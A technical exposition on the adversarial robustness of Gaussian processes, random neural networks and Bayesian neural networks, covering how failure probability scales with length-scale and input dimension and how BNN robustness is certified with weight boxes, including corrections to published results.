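The failure probability φ depends only on ℓδ/ε, so halving the length-scale ℓ has the same effect as doubling the perturbation size ε. With δ/ε = 2, φ is 4.6% at ℓ = 1 and 32% at ℓ = 0.5. For the prior, this equivalence is exact and doesn't depend on the gradient rule, because halving the length-scale is the same as squeezing the sampled function's input axis by a factor of two.

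Conditioning on data breaks the exact equivalence, since the training inputs stay where they are when the axis is squeezed. The sensitivity remains. For the running example with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the gradient rule gives:

| Length-scale | Mean slope at x* = 1 | Standard deviation of the slope | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.54 | 1.93 | 32% |
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.80 | 4.0% |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.45 | 0.004% |

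The observation f(0) = 1 can't help to choose among these rows. Under the prior, f(0) is standard normal for every length-scale, so the observation is equally likely in all three cases. The running answer of about 4% therefore depends entirely on the assumption that ℓ = 1. Someone who considered the three length-scales equally plausible would average the probabilities and get 12%, nearly all of it from the shortest length-scale.

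More data narrow the range of plausible length-scales, but φ is so sensitive to the length-scale ℓ that a modest error still matters. The relative error in φ is largest when failures are rare. At δ/ε = 4 under the prior, reducing ℓ from 1 to 0.8 raises φ from 0.006% to 0.14%, a factor of about 22. Overestimating ℓ is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes the functions look flatter and the model look more robust than they are.

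Measured robustness also depends on how the kernel parameters are fitted. Patanè and colleagues found in experiments that GPs became more robust as these parameters were trained for more epochs, and concluded more broadly that robustness improves with accurate posterior estimation. Two GPs with the same data and kernel family can therefore differ in robustness because one was fitted for longer. The researchers' robustness measure concerns the averaged prediction, so it doesn't show what happened to φ.

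### A bound for one perturbed image

Maeshima and Otsuka give an upper bound on the probability that an attack makes their GP classifier, which labels an input by the sign of a randomly drawn value, assign the wrong label. The bound depends on the norm of the perturbation, the kernel, and the distance between the closest pair of training points with different labels. The distance enters the bound through the kernel value for that pair, which measures how similar the two points are.

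Two training points are enough to see where these dependences come from. Put a point with label +1 at x₁ and a point with label −1 at x₂, a distance D apart, with no noise. Move the input a distance r from x₁ towards x₂. With the squared exponential kernel, the posterior mean there is

m = (k(x', x₁) − k(x', x₂)) / (1 − k(x₁, x₂))

and the probability of drawing a negative value is Φ(−m/s), where s is the posterior standard deviation. With D = 1, ℓ = 1 and r = 0.4, this gives 9%. Moving the opposite-class point away to D = 2 lowers it to 1.7%, and halving the length-scale while keeping D = 1 raises it to 31%.

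For smooth functions, the mean stays near 1 close to x₁ and the standard deviation grows in proportion to r, so the error probability falls roughly like exp(−c/r²) as r shrinks. Halving r from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it from 9% to less than one in 100 million. With the exponential kernel, the standard deviation would grow like √r, and the probability would fall far more slowly.

A real training set has more than two points, but a calculation with only a few of them still gives an upper limit on the posterior variance with all of them, because conditioning on more data never increases a GP's variance. In the running example, a second noise-free observation at x = 2 would lower the variance at x = 1 from 0.632 to 0.352. The first version of the paper wrongly states in its proof sketch that the variance increases as training points are added, but the lemma in its appendix correctly proves that it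 decreases.

Unlike the variance, the posterior mean can rise or fall when a training image is added. If it falls enough, the error probability goes up even though the variance has gone down. Any bound that relies on the nearest opposite-class point therefore needs a condition that limits the influence of the other points. Maeshima and Otsuka use a proximity assumption, which restricts their result to perturbed inputs close to the relevant training data. No such bound could be useful far from the data, because the mean returns to zero and the two labels become equally likely.

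They tested the bound on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 90 pairs of classes, a perturbation of norm 10 and several settings of the kernel parameters. Changing the parameters changed the bound, as the theory predicts. In some cases, however, the probability of a successful attack was above the supposed upper limit, although the abstract presents the experiment as a confirmation. Either these cases broke the theorem's assumptions or the theorem is missing one. The missing assumption may be an inequality used in the proof of another lemma, which limits one of its quantities to less than the kernel value between the two training points. The theorem does not list this as a condition. Until this is resolved, the result is better used to see which factors matter than to certify a classifier.

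Even a corrected version would not bound φ, because it concerns only one perturbed image, not a region. Moving towards the nearest training image of the other class is a sensible guess for an attack, but a particular sampled function may be easier to fool in another direction. How much this matters depends on how smooth the functions are and how many directions the attacker can choose from.

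## How does the number of input dimensions change the perturbation needed?

As the number of input dimensions of a random function grows, an attacker usually has to change a smaller fraction of an input to flip the sign of the output. With d dimensions, the fraction is about 1/√d for several kinds of prior, which gives 3.6% for a 28 × 28 grey image (d = 784) and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour image (d = 150,528). The theorems behind this apply to functions drawn from the prior, mainly networks with random weights. They treat the sign of the output as the label, so failure here means a change of sign rather than a change in the output of more than δ.

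### A random linear function

Take f(x) = w · x, where the d weights in w are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For large d, the length of w is close to 1. Since w is the gradient of f, moving the input a distance t in the direction of w changes the output by about t, the largest change possible for that distance.

The output itself is small compared with the length of the input, ‖x‖, because its d terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Its standard deviation is ‖x‖/√d, so a move of about that length is enough to bring it to zero. If the attacker can move the input by a fraction ε of its length, the probability of a flip is

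φ ≈ 2Φ(ε√d) − 1

| Input | d | Typical fraction, 1/√d | φ at ε = 0.1% | φ at ε = 1% | φ at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 grey image | 784 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 22% | 99.5% |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 42% | Almost 100% |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.26% | 30% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

These high probabilities depend on the attacker knowing w. If the attacker has to pick a direction at right angles to x before w is drawn, the probability of a flip within a fraction ε is arctan(ε)/π, which doesn't depend on d. At ε = 10%, this is 3.2%, compared with 99.5% for an attacker who knows w when d = 784.

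### The length-scale has to grow with the dimension

The 1/√d rule also depends on how the prior changes as d grows. The kernel from the running example extends to d dimensions as exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2ℓ²). At each input, a function drawn from this prior has d independent slopes with standard deviation 1/ℓ, so its gradient has length about √d/ℓ.

With ℓ = 1, δ = 0.2 and perturbations of length up to 0.1, a sampled function fails under the gradient rule when its gradient is longer than 2. If the length-scale stays fixed as inputs are added, the probability of failure rises from 4.6% in one dimension to 14% in two, 55% in five and 95% in ten.

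The output has a standard deviation of 1, so the distance to a sign change is about ℓ/√d. For an input of length 28 in 784 dimensions, this is 0.13% of the input's length if ℓ = 1 and 3.6% if ℓ = 28. The 1/√d rule therefore holds only if the length-scale grows in proportion to the length of the inputs. This assumption is often reasonable for images, because distances between images also grow like √d when the range of each pixel stays the same.

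### How close can a sign change be?

De Palma and colleagues prove that sign changes are unlikely to be much closer than 1/√d of the input's length. Their theorem covers GPs with mean zero for which there are constants C and M such that, for all inputs x and x',

standard deviation of f(x) ≥ C‖x‖

standard deviation of f(x) − f(x') ≤ M · C · ‖x − x'‖

M limits how quickly the function can change relative to the size of its output. For the linear function, M is 1. The squared exponential kernel violates the first condition for very long inputs because its variance is the same everywhere. However, the proof uses that condition only at x*, so it still works if ℓ is at least ‖x*‖/M.

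For perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε‖x*‖, the result is

φ ≤ L · M · ε√d

where L grows slowly with d, roughly like (ln d)^1.5. Most of the risk comes from functions whose output at x* is already close to zero, and the probability of this is proportional to how close it has to be. Halving ε therefore only halves the bound. With a fixed threshold δ and a smooth kernel, φ falls much faster, because no function starts close to failure.

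The constants are very loose. For d = 784, L is about 103, so with M = 1 the theorem guarantees φ ≤ 5% only for ε up to 0.0017%. The linear function reaches 5% at ε = 0.22%, which is about 130 times as large. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants aren't sharp, and Dudley's theorem is again one source of the looseness.

The theorem applies to infinitely wide random ReLU networks with almost any combination of fully connected layers, convolutional layers (which apply the same weights at every position in an image), skip connections and pooling. M is the square root of the number of input pixels divided by the number of pixels left just before the network flattens the image into a list. A network that pools a 28 × 28 image down to 7 × 7 has M = 4, so the guaranteed distance is a quarter as long as it would be without pooling. If the network pools the whole image into a single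 pixel, M is 28 and the guaranteed fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/d instead of 1/√d. Pooling weakens the guarantee, but this doesn't show that it makes networks fragile.

De Palma and colleagues also give a much tighter bound for a direction chosen in advance. The probability of a sign change is at most the expected number of zeros along the line, which Rice's formula gives exactly. For M = 1 and ε = 10%, the bound is 7%, about twice the 3.2% for the linear function. As in the linear case, the bound doesn't depend on d.

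### Why a gradient step works

Other theorems show that perturbations of about 1/√d of the input's length usually exist, and that they are easy to find. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the network

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

Here k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wⱼ is a random vector like w in the linear case. For an input of length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. A step of constant length against the gradient therefore flips the output's sign, provided the gradient doesn't change much along the way.

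The gradient changes very little if ψ is smooth. In any fixed direction, the curvature of f is of order 1/d, because each hidden unit contributes the square of a number of order 1/√d and the random signs aⱼ keep the sum from growing. The curvature in the worst direction is about √d times larger, or 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. Over a step of length 1, the gradient therefore changes by about 1/√d, while its length stays near 1. This makes the network almost linear over the distance of the attack, even though it can be highly nonlinear as a whole.

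A ReLU network has no curvature in this sense, but its gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. For d = 784, a perturbation of length 1 that is independent of the weights and perpendicular to x switches only about 1.1% of the units. Bubeck and colleagues directly bound the change in gradient for all perturbations within a certain distance. They note that, for ReLU networks, the step can even use the same direction for every input.

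Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the argument to several layers. With probability at least 1 − γ, a step along the gradient flips the sign using a fraction of at most

constant · √(ln(1/γ)/d)

of the input's length. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is unavoidable because, when the depth grows like a power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. Such a function hardly ever changes sign, so it has no adversarial examples, but it is also useless as a classifier.

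These proofs also limited the width, which left open whether extremely wide networks, and the GPs they approach, were more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, show that they aren't. Their proof only requires the function to be nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction, so it needs no upper limit on width and also covers GPs. For two layers and ReLU activations, their formula for the limiting success rate of a gradient step simplifies to 2Φ(ε√d) − 1, the same as for the linear function. For the success rate to approach 100% as d grows, ε√d must also grow, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

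### Near a boundary without being nearly linear

Adversarial examples can also follow from geometry alone. If a fully connected random network has no biases and its activation functions are odd, meaning ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), then f(−x) = −f(x). Inputs with positive outputs and those with negative outputs therefore each take up half of any sphere around zero. The distribution of the first layer's weights is the same in every direction, so a fixed input is no more robust than a random point on its sphere.

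A flat cut through the centre of a sphere leaves the fewest points near the border of any division into equal halves. A linear function makes this cut. In 784 dimensions, 99.5% of the sphere's points are less than 10% of the radius away from the cut. Therefore no network of this kind, however deep or nonlinear, can be more robust to sign changes than the random linear function.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies this idea to convolutional networks. These are harder to analyse because their weights act on small patches, so the symmetry covers only rotations of the channel values that are the same at every position. The guaranteed distance therefore depends mainly on the number of channels, not on the total number of input dimensions. For a guarantee with 95% probability, the distance is shorter than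 the input itself only if there are at least about 120 channels in the least favourable case, or about 12 in the most favourable, whereas colour images have three.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) improves on this. It proves that adversarial examples exist at a distance of order 1/√d times the input's length, where d is the number of entries across all positions and channels, provided most entries are not close to zero. One gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 95%. However, the theorem requires the number of channels in every layer, including the input, to grow at least logarithmically with the number of positions. A colour image has three channels at any resolution, so the theorem stops applying when the resolution is high enough.

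The main conditions of these results differ as follows:

| Result | Depth and activation | Width | How to find the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d (for ReLU, also somewhat more than d) | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Constant depth, ReLU | For example, every width polynomial in every other | One gradient step |
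| Montanari and Wu | Constant depth, almost any activation | Any width that grows with d | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, any depth if odd, constant depth if ReLU | No upper limit | No method given |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Convolutional, constant depth, smooth | Limited growth between layers | One gradient step |

### Measurements on random and trained networks

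De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling on several random architectures. For each input size, they drew 200 networks and attacked each one at 10 random images, keeping the closest adversarial example that any of several attacks found. For inputs with about 100 or more dimensions, the median distances agreed well with the theory. As a fraction of the image's norm, they fell as 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, whether the attacks used the Euclidean norm, the max norm or the sum of absolute changes. Attacks can miss the closest adversarial example, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.

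They then trained networks of one of these architectures to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and others to separate two groups of classes in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The attacks tried to change the label the network gave, whether or not that label was correct. On MNIST, training hardly changed the median distance for training and test images but reduced it for random images. On CIFAR10, training reduced it for all three kinds of image by a factor of about three.

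The CIFAR10 networks were 98.8% accurate on training images but only 82.5% on test images. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the networks may have relied on noise-like patterns in the data, which small perturbations can easily change. They also note that MNIST digits all have a black background and a similar size, which may make it easier for a network to place them far from a boundary.

The share of random images with an adversarial example within a given distance grew in proportion to the distance, except at the longest distances. The linear formula behaves the same way, since 2Φ(ε√d) − 1 is about 0.8ε√d when ε is small. Fewer of the training and test images were very close to a boundary, because the networks usually classified them with high confidence. This is one clear difference between a trained network and a draw from the prior.

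### From the prior to the posterior

A Bayesian model makes predictions from its posterior, so results about the prior are useful only if they still hold after conditioning on data. De Palma and colleagues describe one case in which they do, where the true function is itself drawn from the prior. If we condition on its values at the training inputs and then sample a function from the posterior, that sample has the same distribution as one from the prior when averaged over all possible true functions.

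In the running example, the posterior variance at x = 1 given f(0) is 0.632. If f(0) also varies from one true function to another, the posterior mean at x = 1 varies with it. This adds a variance of 0.368, which brings the total back to the prior variance of 1.

If φ is 1% under the prior, the posterior values of φ average 1% across training sets, so at most one training set in ten can have a posterior φ above 10%. This assumes that a random network generated the labels, which isn't true of real data. De Palma and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that their guarantee extends to trained networks if the labels look typical of the prior.

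For the squared exponential kernel, we can calculate how much the data change the gradient. Suppose the single observation f(0) = 1 is at the origin of a d-dimensional space, x* is at distance 1 from it, and ℓ = 1. The slope of a posterior function along the line through the two points has mean −0.607 and standard deviation 0.795, as before. In the other d − 1 directions, the slopes keep their prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

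In general, n observations affect the slopes at x* in at most n directions. A GP trained on 100 images of 784 pixels therefore leaves the slopes in at least 684 directions unchanged, and the gradient of a posterior function is typically at least √684/ℓ long, at most about 7% shorter than under the prior. With ℓ = 28 and an input of length 28, the perturbation needed for a posterior function with the value 1 at x* would be at most about 3.8% of the input's length, compared with 3.6% for a prior function with the same value. Training on 100 images therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows the sampled function.

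Having more training images than pixels makes it possible for the data to constrain every direction, but doesn't guarantee it. If a pixel is black in x* and in every training image, the slope for that pixel keeps its full prior variance however many images there are. An attacker who can brighten such pixels can move the input in directions where the posterior over slopes is the same as the prior.

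Ordinary training shows a similar effect when data are scarce. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem by Vardi and colleagues on two-layer ReLU networks trained until they classify every training example correctly. These networks are non-robust when the number of examples is at most about the square root of the number of input dimensions, which is only 28 for MNIST-sized images.

Training can raise or lower adversarial robustness. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes networks that become nearly constant around their training points late in training, while their robustness rises. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports experiments in which more training epochs improved accuracy on clean data but lowered robustness. It also finds that the initial weights affect robustness after training. The random initial network therefore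 influences the trained network's robustness but doesn't determine it.

Two papers from 2026 also suggest that dimension only partly explains the perturbation needed to attack trained networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) trained 16 models at each of several image resolutions. Adversarial training produced the most robust model in all but one case, and in two of the three tasks the best architecture changed with the resolution. If the 1/√d rule held for these models, doubling an image's width and height would cut the mean squared change per pixel needed for an attack to a quarter. Differences in architecture and training could easily hide or exaggerate this effect.

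*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares published ImageNet classifiers by measuring the effective number of dimensions of the region of inputs that each one assigns to a class. The more robust classifiers had regions with fewer dimensions that were further from images of random noise. This is a correlation, but it shows that networks trained for the same kind of input can differ greatly in robustness, which a formula containing only d cannot predict.

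## How is the probability certified for Bayesian neural networks?

The bounds for a GP require the difference between two outputs to be normally distributed. In a BNN it isn't, even if every weight is normal. For example, the output of the small network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) depends on the product of two weights, and a product of two normal variables isn't normal. Wicker and colleagues objected in 2020 to analysing the GP that a very wide BNN approaches, because the guarantee would then apply to the GP and not to the network. Their method works with the weights instead, because their distribution is known.

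### The set of safe weights

A set of weights w is safe if the network with those weights maps every input in T into the safe output set S. Let H contain all the safe weights. Then

P_safe(T, S) = P(w is in H)

This exactly restates a question about random functions as one about how much of the posterior lies in a region H of weight space. However, H can have a complicated shape and may consist of several separate pieces. Even checking whether one w belongs to H is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

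A lower bound needs only part of H. If a region lies entirely inside H, its posterior probability can't exceed P_safe. Boxes are convenient regions because, when the posterior is normal with independent weights, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities. The algorithm therefore builds boxes:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a fixed number of standard deviations in both directions.
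3. Compute limits on the output that hold for every input in T and all weights in the box.
4. Keep the box if these limits lie inside S, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat N times, then calculate the total posterior probability of the boxes that remain.

The random draws only determine which regions of weight space the method checks. Unlucky draws lower the bound but never invalidate it, so the bound has no confidence level, unlike an estimate from sampled functions.

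### A network with two weights

Let f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and suppose that after training w₁ and w₂ are independent and normal, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Let T be the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 and S be all outputs up to 1.5. When both weights are positive, the output is highest at x = 1.1, so the network is safe if w₁w₂ is at most 1.364. Numerical integration gives P_safe = 99.2%.

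Now suppose the algorithm draws three sets of weights and lets each weight vary by one standard deviation:

| Draw (w₁, w₂) | Box for w₁ | Box for w₂ | Highest output | Result | Probability of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.05, 0.90) | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 1.27 | Keep | 29.8% |
| (0.95, 1.10) | 0.85 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.39 | Keep | 29.8% |
| (1.15, 1.10) | 1.05 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.65 | Discard | Not counted |

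The two remaining boxes touch only at an edge, so the certified bound is 59.6%. The third draw is safe, with a highest output of 1.39, but its box also contains unsafe networks, so the algorithm discards the whole box.

### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest way to compute limits on the output is interval bound propagation. At each layer, it multiplies the ends of each weight's interval by the ends of the corresponding input's interval and takes the smallest and largest of the four products. It then sums the smallest products and the largest products separately over the inputs, adds the bias's lower and upper limits to the respective sums, and applies the activation function to both results.

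In the two-weight network this gives the exact highest output, but intervals are often too wide because they are computed separately for each unit, even though the units share the same input. For example, if two hidden units both output x and the network subtracts one from the other, its output is always 0. But if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval propagation gives an output range of −0.2 to 0.2.

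Linear bound propagation instead keeps a straight-line upper and lower bound on each unit, written in terms of the original inputs and weights. In the subtraction example, the two x terms cancel and the result is exactly 0. A BNN needs an extra step because the weights vary as well as the inputs, and the product of a weight w and a unit's value z isn't linear. If w_L and z_L are their lowest values, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) can't be negative, so

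wz ≥ w_L z + z_L w − w_L z_L

The right-hand side is linear in w and z. A similar inequality gives an upper bound.

In their 2020 tests, Wicker and colleagues found that linear propagation gave slightly tighter bounds than interval propagation but took about five times as long. One test used a BNN that warns pilots about possible mid-air collisions, with four inputs, 512 hidden units and nine possible warnings. For four safety properties, interval propagation took 26 to 136 seconds per property and linear propagation took 139 to 723 seconds, with 2,000 to 10,500 draws. The published lower bounds ranged from 97.0% to 99.99%. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units, they reported bounds above 90% on more than half of 100 test images. However, the code that produced these percentages had an error.

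### Overlapping boxes

If boxes overlap, adding up their probabilities counts some weights twice. In the two-weight example, a further draw at (1, 1) gives another safe box, in which both weights run from 0.9 to 1.1. Its probability is 46.6%, and adding this to the 59.6% for the first two boxes gives 106%, which is impossible. The new box shares 18.2% of the posterior with each of the first two. Subtracting both overlaps gives the correct total, 69.9%.

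With more boxes, the full correction has to account for weights that lie in three or more of them. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues avoided this with a Bonferroni bound. The standard version subtracts the overlap of every pair from the sum. This can subtract too much, but the result never exceeds the true total, so it is a safe lower bound. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so its probability is easy to calculate.

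*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) found that the 2020 code combined boxes incorrectly. For each weight, the code joined the intervals from all the boxes and calculated the probability that the weight falls in the combined interval, then multiplied these probabilities. For the two boxes in the table, w₁ would run from 0.85 to 1.15 and w₂ from 0.80 to 1.20, which gives 82.7% instead of 59.6%. The difference comes from two unchecked corners. One of them contains the weights (1.15, 1.20), whose output reaches 1.52 and is therefore unsafe.

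Batten and colleagues concluded that the published algorithm was correct but that its implementation had produced large overestimates. They asked two machine-learning experts to review that part of the code without mentioning an error, and both found the same error. They recomputed the MNIST results but not the collision-avoidance figures of 97.0% to 99.99%, which therefore can't be relied on as lower bounds.

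### Boxes with many weights

Even with correct code, a box of fixed width covers very little of the posterior when a network has many weights. A normal weight falls within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time. The probability that 1,000 independent weights all do so is about 7%, and for 10,000 it is about 2 in a trillion. Batten and colleagues point out that using more boxes of the same size doesn't solve this, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights. Their argument is more convincing than Wicker and colleagues' claim that the number of draws only needs to grow with the square of the number of hidden units.

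Wider boxes do solve the coverage problem. To contain 90% of the posterior, a box centred on the mean has to extend this far on each side:

| Number of weights | Standard deviations on each side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 269,322 (two hidden layers of 256 units, for MNIST) | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 |

The box's width grows slowly, but the output bounds must hold for every network in the box, including those with all the weights at their worst ends together. Suppose a hidden unit adds up 784 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight has standard deviation σ. If the weights are independent, their deviations mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of 28σ. A box that extends 5.1 standard deviations from each weight's mean allows the sum to shift by about 4,000σ, or 143 times its standard deviation. Practically no draw from the posterior comes close to this limit.

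Whether this matters depends on σ. If σ is 0.00001, the sum can shift by at most 0.04, and the proof may still succeed. If σ is 0.001, the limit is 4, and the bounds in later layers may become too loose to be useful. Batten and colleagues report that the MNIST networks from the 2020 paper have standard deviations of about 0.00001, so certification was possible for such large networks partly because their posteriors were extremely narrow.

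A certified probability can therefore be low even when the networks are robust, because the draws may have missed safe regions or the limits on the output may have been too loose to prove that a region was safe. More draws can help with the first problem but don't fully fix the second. Wicker and colleagues note that their bounds need not converge to the true probability as the number of draws grows.

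### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

An upper bound helps to distinguish these cases. If every network in a box is unsafe, P_safe can be at most 1 minus the probability of that box. Wicker and colleagues added this calculation to the method in 2023. A low lower bound means that most sampled networks fail if the upper bound is close to it, but is inconclusive if the gap is wide.

To prove that a box is unsafe, it is enough to show that each network in it has at least one bad input. In the two-weight example, suppose both weights run from 1.2 to 1.4. At x = 1.1, every network in this box has an output of at least 1.58, so all of them are unsafe. An adversarial attack can help to find such an input. Bounding the output over the whole of T would not prove this, because the output can be as low as 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.30 and its range overlaps the safe set. The box has a probability of 0.05%, so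 the probability that a sampled network is safe is at most 99.95%.

The largest experiment in the 2023 paper used 40 BNNs that advise an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. Each network had one hidden layer of 125 units. Wicker and colleagues divided the entire input space into about 1.8 million small regions and computed both bounds for each one. They called a region safe if the lower bound on P_safe was above 98%, and unsafe if the upper bound was below 5%. About 74% of the regions were safe, 21% unsafe, and 6% undecided. Safe regions were least common for the strong left and strong right turns, at 53% and 55%. Computing the two bounds took an average of 0.54 seconds per region, and the whole analysis took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

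Two further tests used regression networks with 100 hidden units. For each test input, they searched for the largest ε at which P_safe was certainly above 70% and the smallest at which it was certainly below 70%. These were typically about 0.03 and 0.06 for a network that predicts the strength of concrete, and about 0.18 and 0.32 for one that predicts a power plant's output. Each bound took under two seconds. (The paper describes the concrete network as the more robust, but these numbers point the other way.)

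However, the certified values can't follow from the settings the paper describes. For the aircraft networks, it used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations on each side. With 1,000 independent normal weights, five such boxes can hold at most 0.002% of the posterior, and these networks have more weights than that. A lower bound above 98% or an upper bound below 5% would therefore be impossible. The ten boxes for the concrete network, which extended only two standard deviations, would hold even less. A mistake like the one in the 2020 code would produce much higher values, but the paper's description isn't enough to identify the cause. Until someone recomputes them, these percentages are best treated as unconfirmed.

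### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues replaced the fixed box size with a search. Their first method, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small box around each draw, widens it in equal steps until the safety check fails, and keeps the last box that passed. In the two-weight example, PIE could extend a box centred on the mean by about 1.68 standard deviations on each side, which certifies 82% of the posterior.

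The second method, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), computes how the output changes with each weight and extends the box further on the side that seems less risky, where the output moves away from the unsafe region. If a weight has no local effect, GIE extends both sides. In the example, higher weights move the output towards 1.5, so GIE extends the box further downwards. If the box grows twice as far downwards as upwards, the certified probability is 91%.

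The gradient only guides the search. A separate check must prove that the final box is safe, so a poor guess can't invalidate the bound. For the same draws and starting size, PIE always certifies at least as much as fixed boxes. The paper claims the same for GIE, but its proof omits the case where GIE's first box, which is already larger than the fixed one, fails a check that the fixed box would pass. This is unlikely to matter if the starting box is small enough.

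All three methods used linear bounds, the corrected calculation and the same number of safety checks per image. The table shows the average certified probability. Each network's name gives the number of hidden layers and the number of units in each. Accuracy under attack comes from a separate test with ε = 0.05.

| Network | ε for the certificate | Accuracy under attack | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
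|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 40% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 42% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 36% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 16% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 2% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 70% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
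| MNIST, 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 54% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 0 | 2% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

GIE more than doubled the bound for the three networks with one hidden layer but raised it much less with two hidden layers. None of the methods certified anything for the largest network. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the run time.

For the CIFAR10 network, only the last three layers had random weights. The paper lists this network's ε as 0, which would mean that the images didn't change. If that entry is correct, the best method certified an average of only 36% even without an adversary, although the network was 72% accurate. In that case, the randomness of the weights alone was enough to make most of the proofs fail.

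Batten and colleagues also estimated each true probability by sampling 50 networks and checking each one. For most models, the sampling estimate was still higher than the certified bound. The 2020 paper had reported a gap of less than 5% for the 2 × 512 network, but the corrected bounds for that network are only 22% to 26%.

### Which posterior does the certificate cover?

These bounds hold for the fitted posterior, which may differ from the true one. A variational approximation normally treats all weights as independent. If it is too narrow, the certificate provides little information about the networks that are plausible under the true posterior.

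A narrow posterior is also easier to certify, because small boxes can cover most of it. If the posterior narrows to a single point, the BNN is a single network and P_safe is either 0 or 1. Of the images that the 1 × 256 network classified correctly, 89% had certified probabilities above 99.9% or below 0.1%. This network's average of 51% therefore mostly reflects the proportion of images on which almost the whole posterior could be certified, rather than disagreement between sampled networks.

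Certified probability can therefore be a misleading way to compare models, because a higher certificate need not mean better resistance to attack. Batten and colleagues trained the 2 × 50 and 2 × 150 networks to have broader posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.001. The 2 × 150 network kept 54% accuracy under attack, compared with 16% for the much narrower 2 × 256 network, but its certified probability at ε = 0.001 was lower, 56% against 74%. The networks also differ in size, and the attacks used a larger ε than the certificates did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of posterior width.

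HMC represents the posterior as a finite list of weight samples. In this case, Wicker and colleagues shrink each box to a single point, so the bound is the proportion of sampled networks that they can prove safe. This takes 0.07 seconds instead of 0.54 for the aircraft networks, and it avoids the problem of covering a high-dimensional space. The guarantee has no sampling error if the deployed system uses exactly those networks. For the true posterior, the proportion is an estimate with the usual Monte Carlo error.

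### Training for a higher certified probability

Besides improving the proof, one can train a BNN that is easier to certify. Wicker and colleagues use an earlier method that bounds the network's output over the perturbed inputs during training and includes the worst case in the likelihood. Weights that fit the clean data but allow large changes in the output then receive less posterior probability. This changes the posterior, so the certificate describes a different model from the one ordinary Bayesian inference would give.

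Making a BNN certifiable can greatly reduce its accuracy. A convolutional BNN trained in the ordinary way on two classes of traffic sign reached 98% accuracy, but the method couldn't certify any of the images tested. Robust training lowered accuracy to 72% but allowed the method to certify the averaged prediction as correct for 54% of 250 images at ε = 2/255. Wicker and colleagues concluded that this accuracy was too low for deployment.

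Another approach restricts the posterior after training to weights proven safe, so every network drawn from it meets the safety requirement. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) did this for BNNs that control a system over an unlimited time. Batten and colleagues note that the optimisation method behind the safety proofs works only for small networks.

### Other stochastic networks

Certification is easier when a model has fewer random quantities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has fixed weights but a random internal code. Its encoder turns an input into a mean and standard deviation for each number in the code. The model draws each number from the corresponding normal distribution, and its decoder turns the code into an output. The MNIST model in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) has only 32 random numbers, compared with hundreds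 of thousands in some of the BNNs above.

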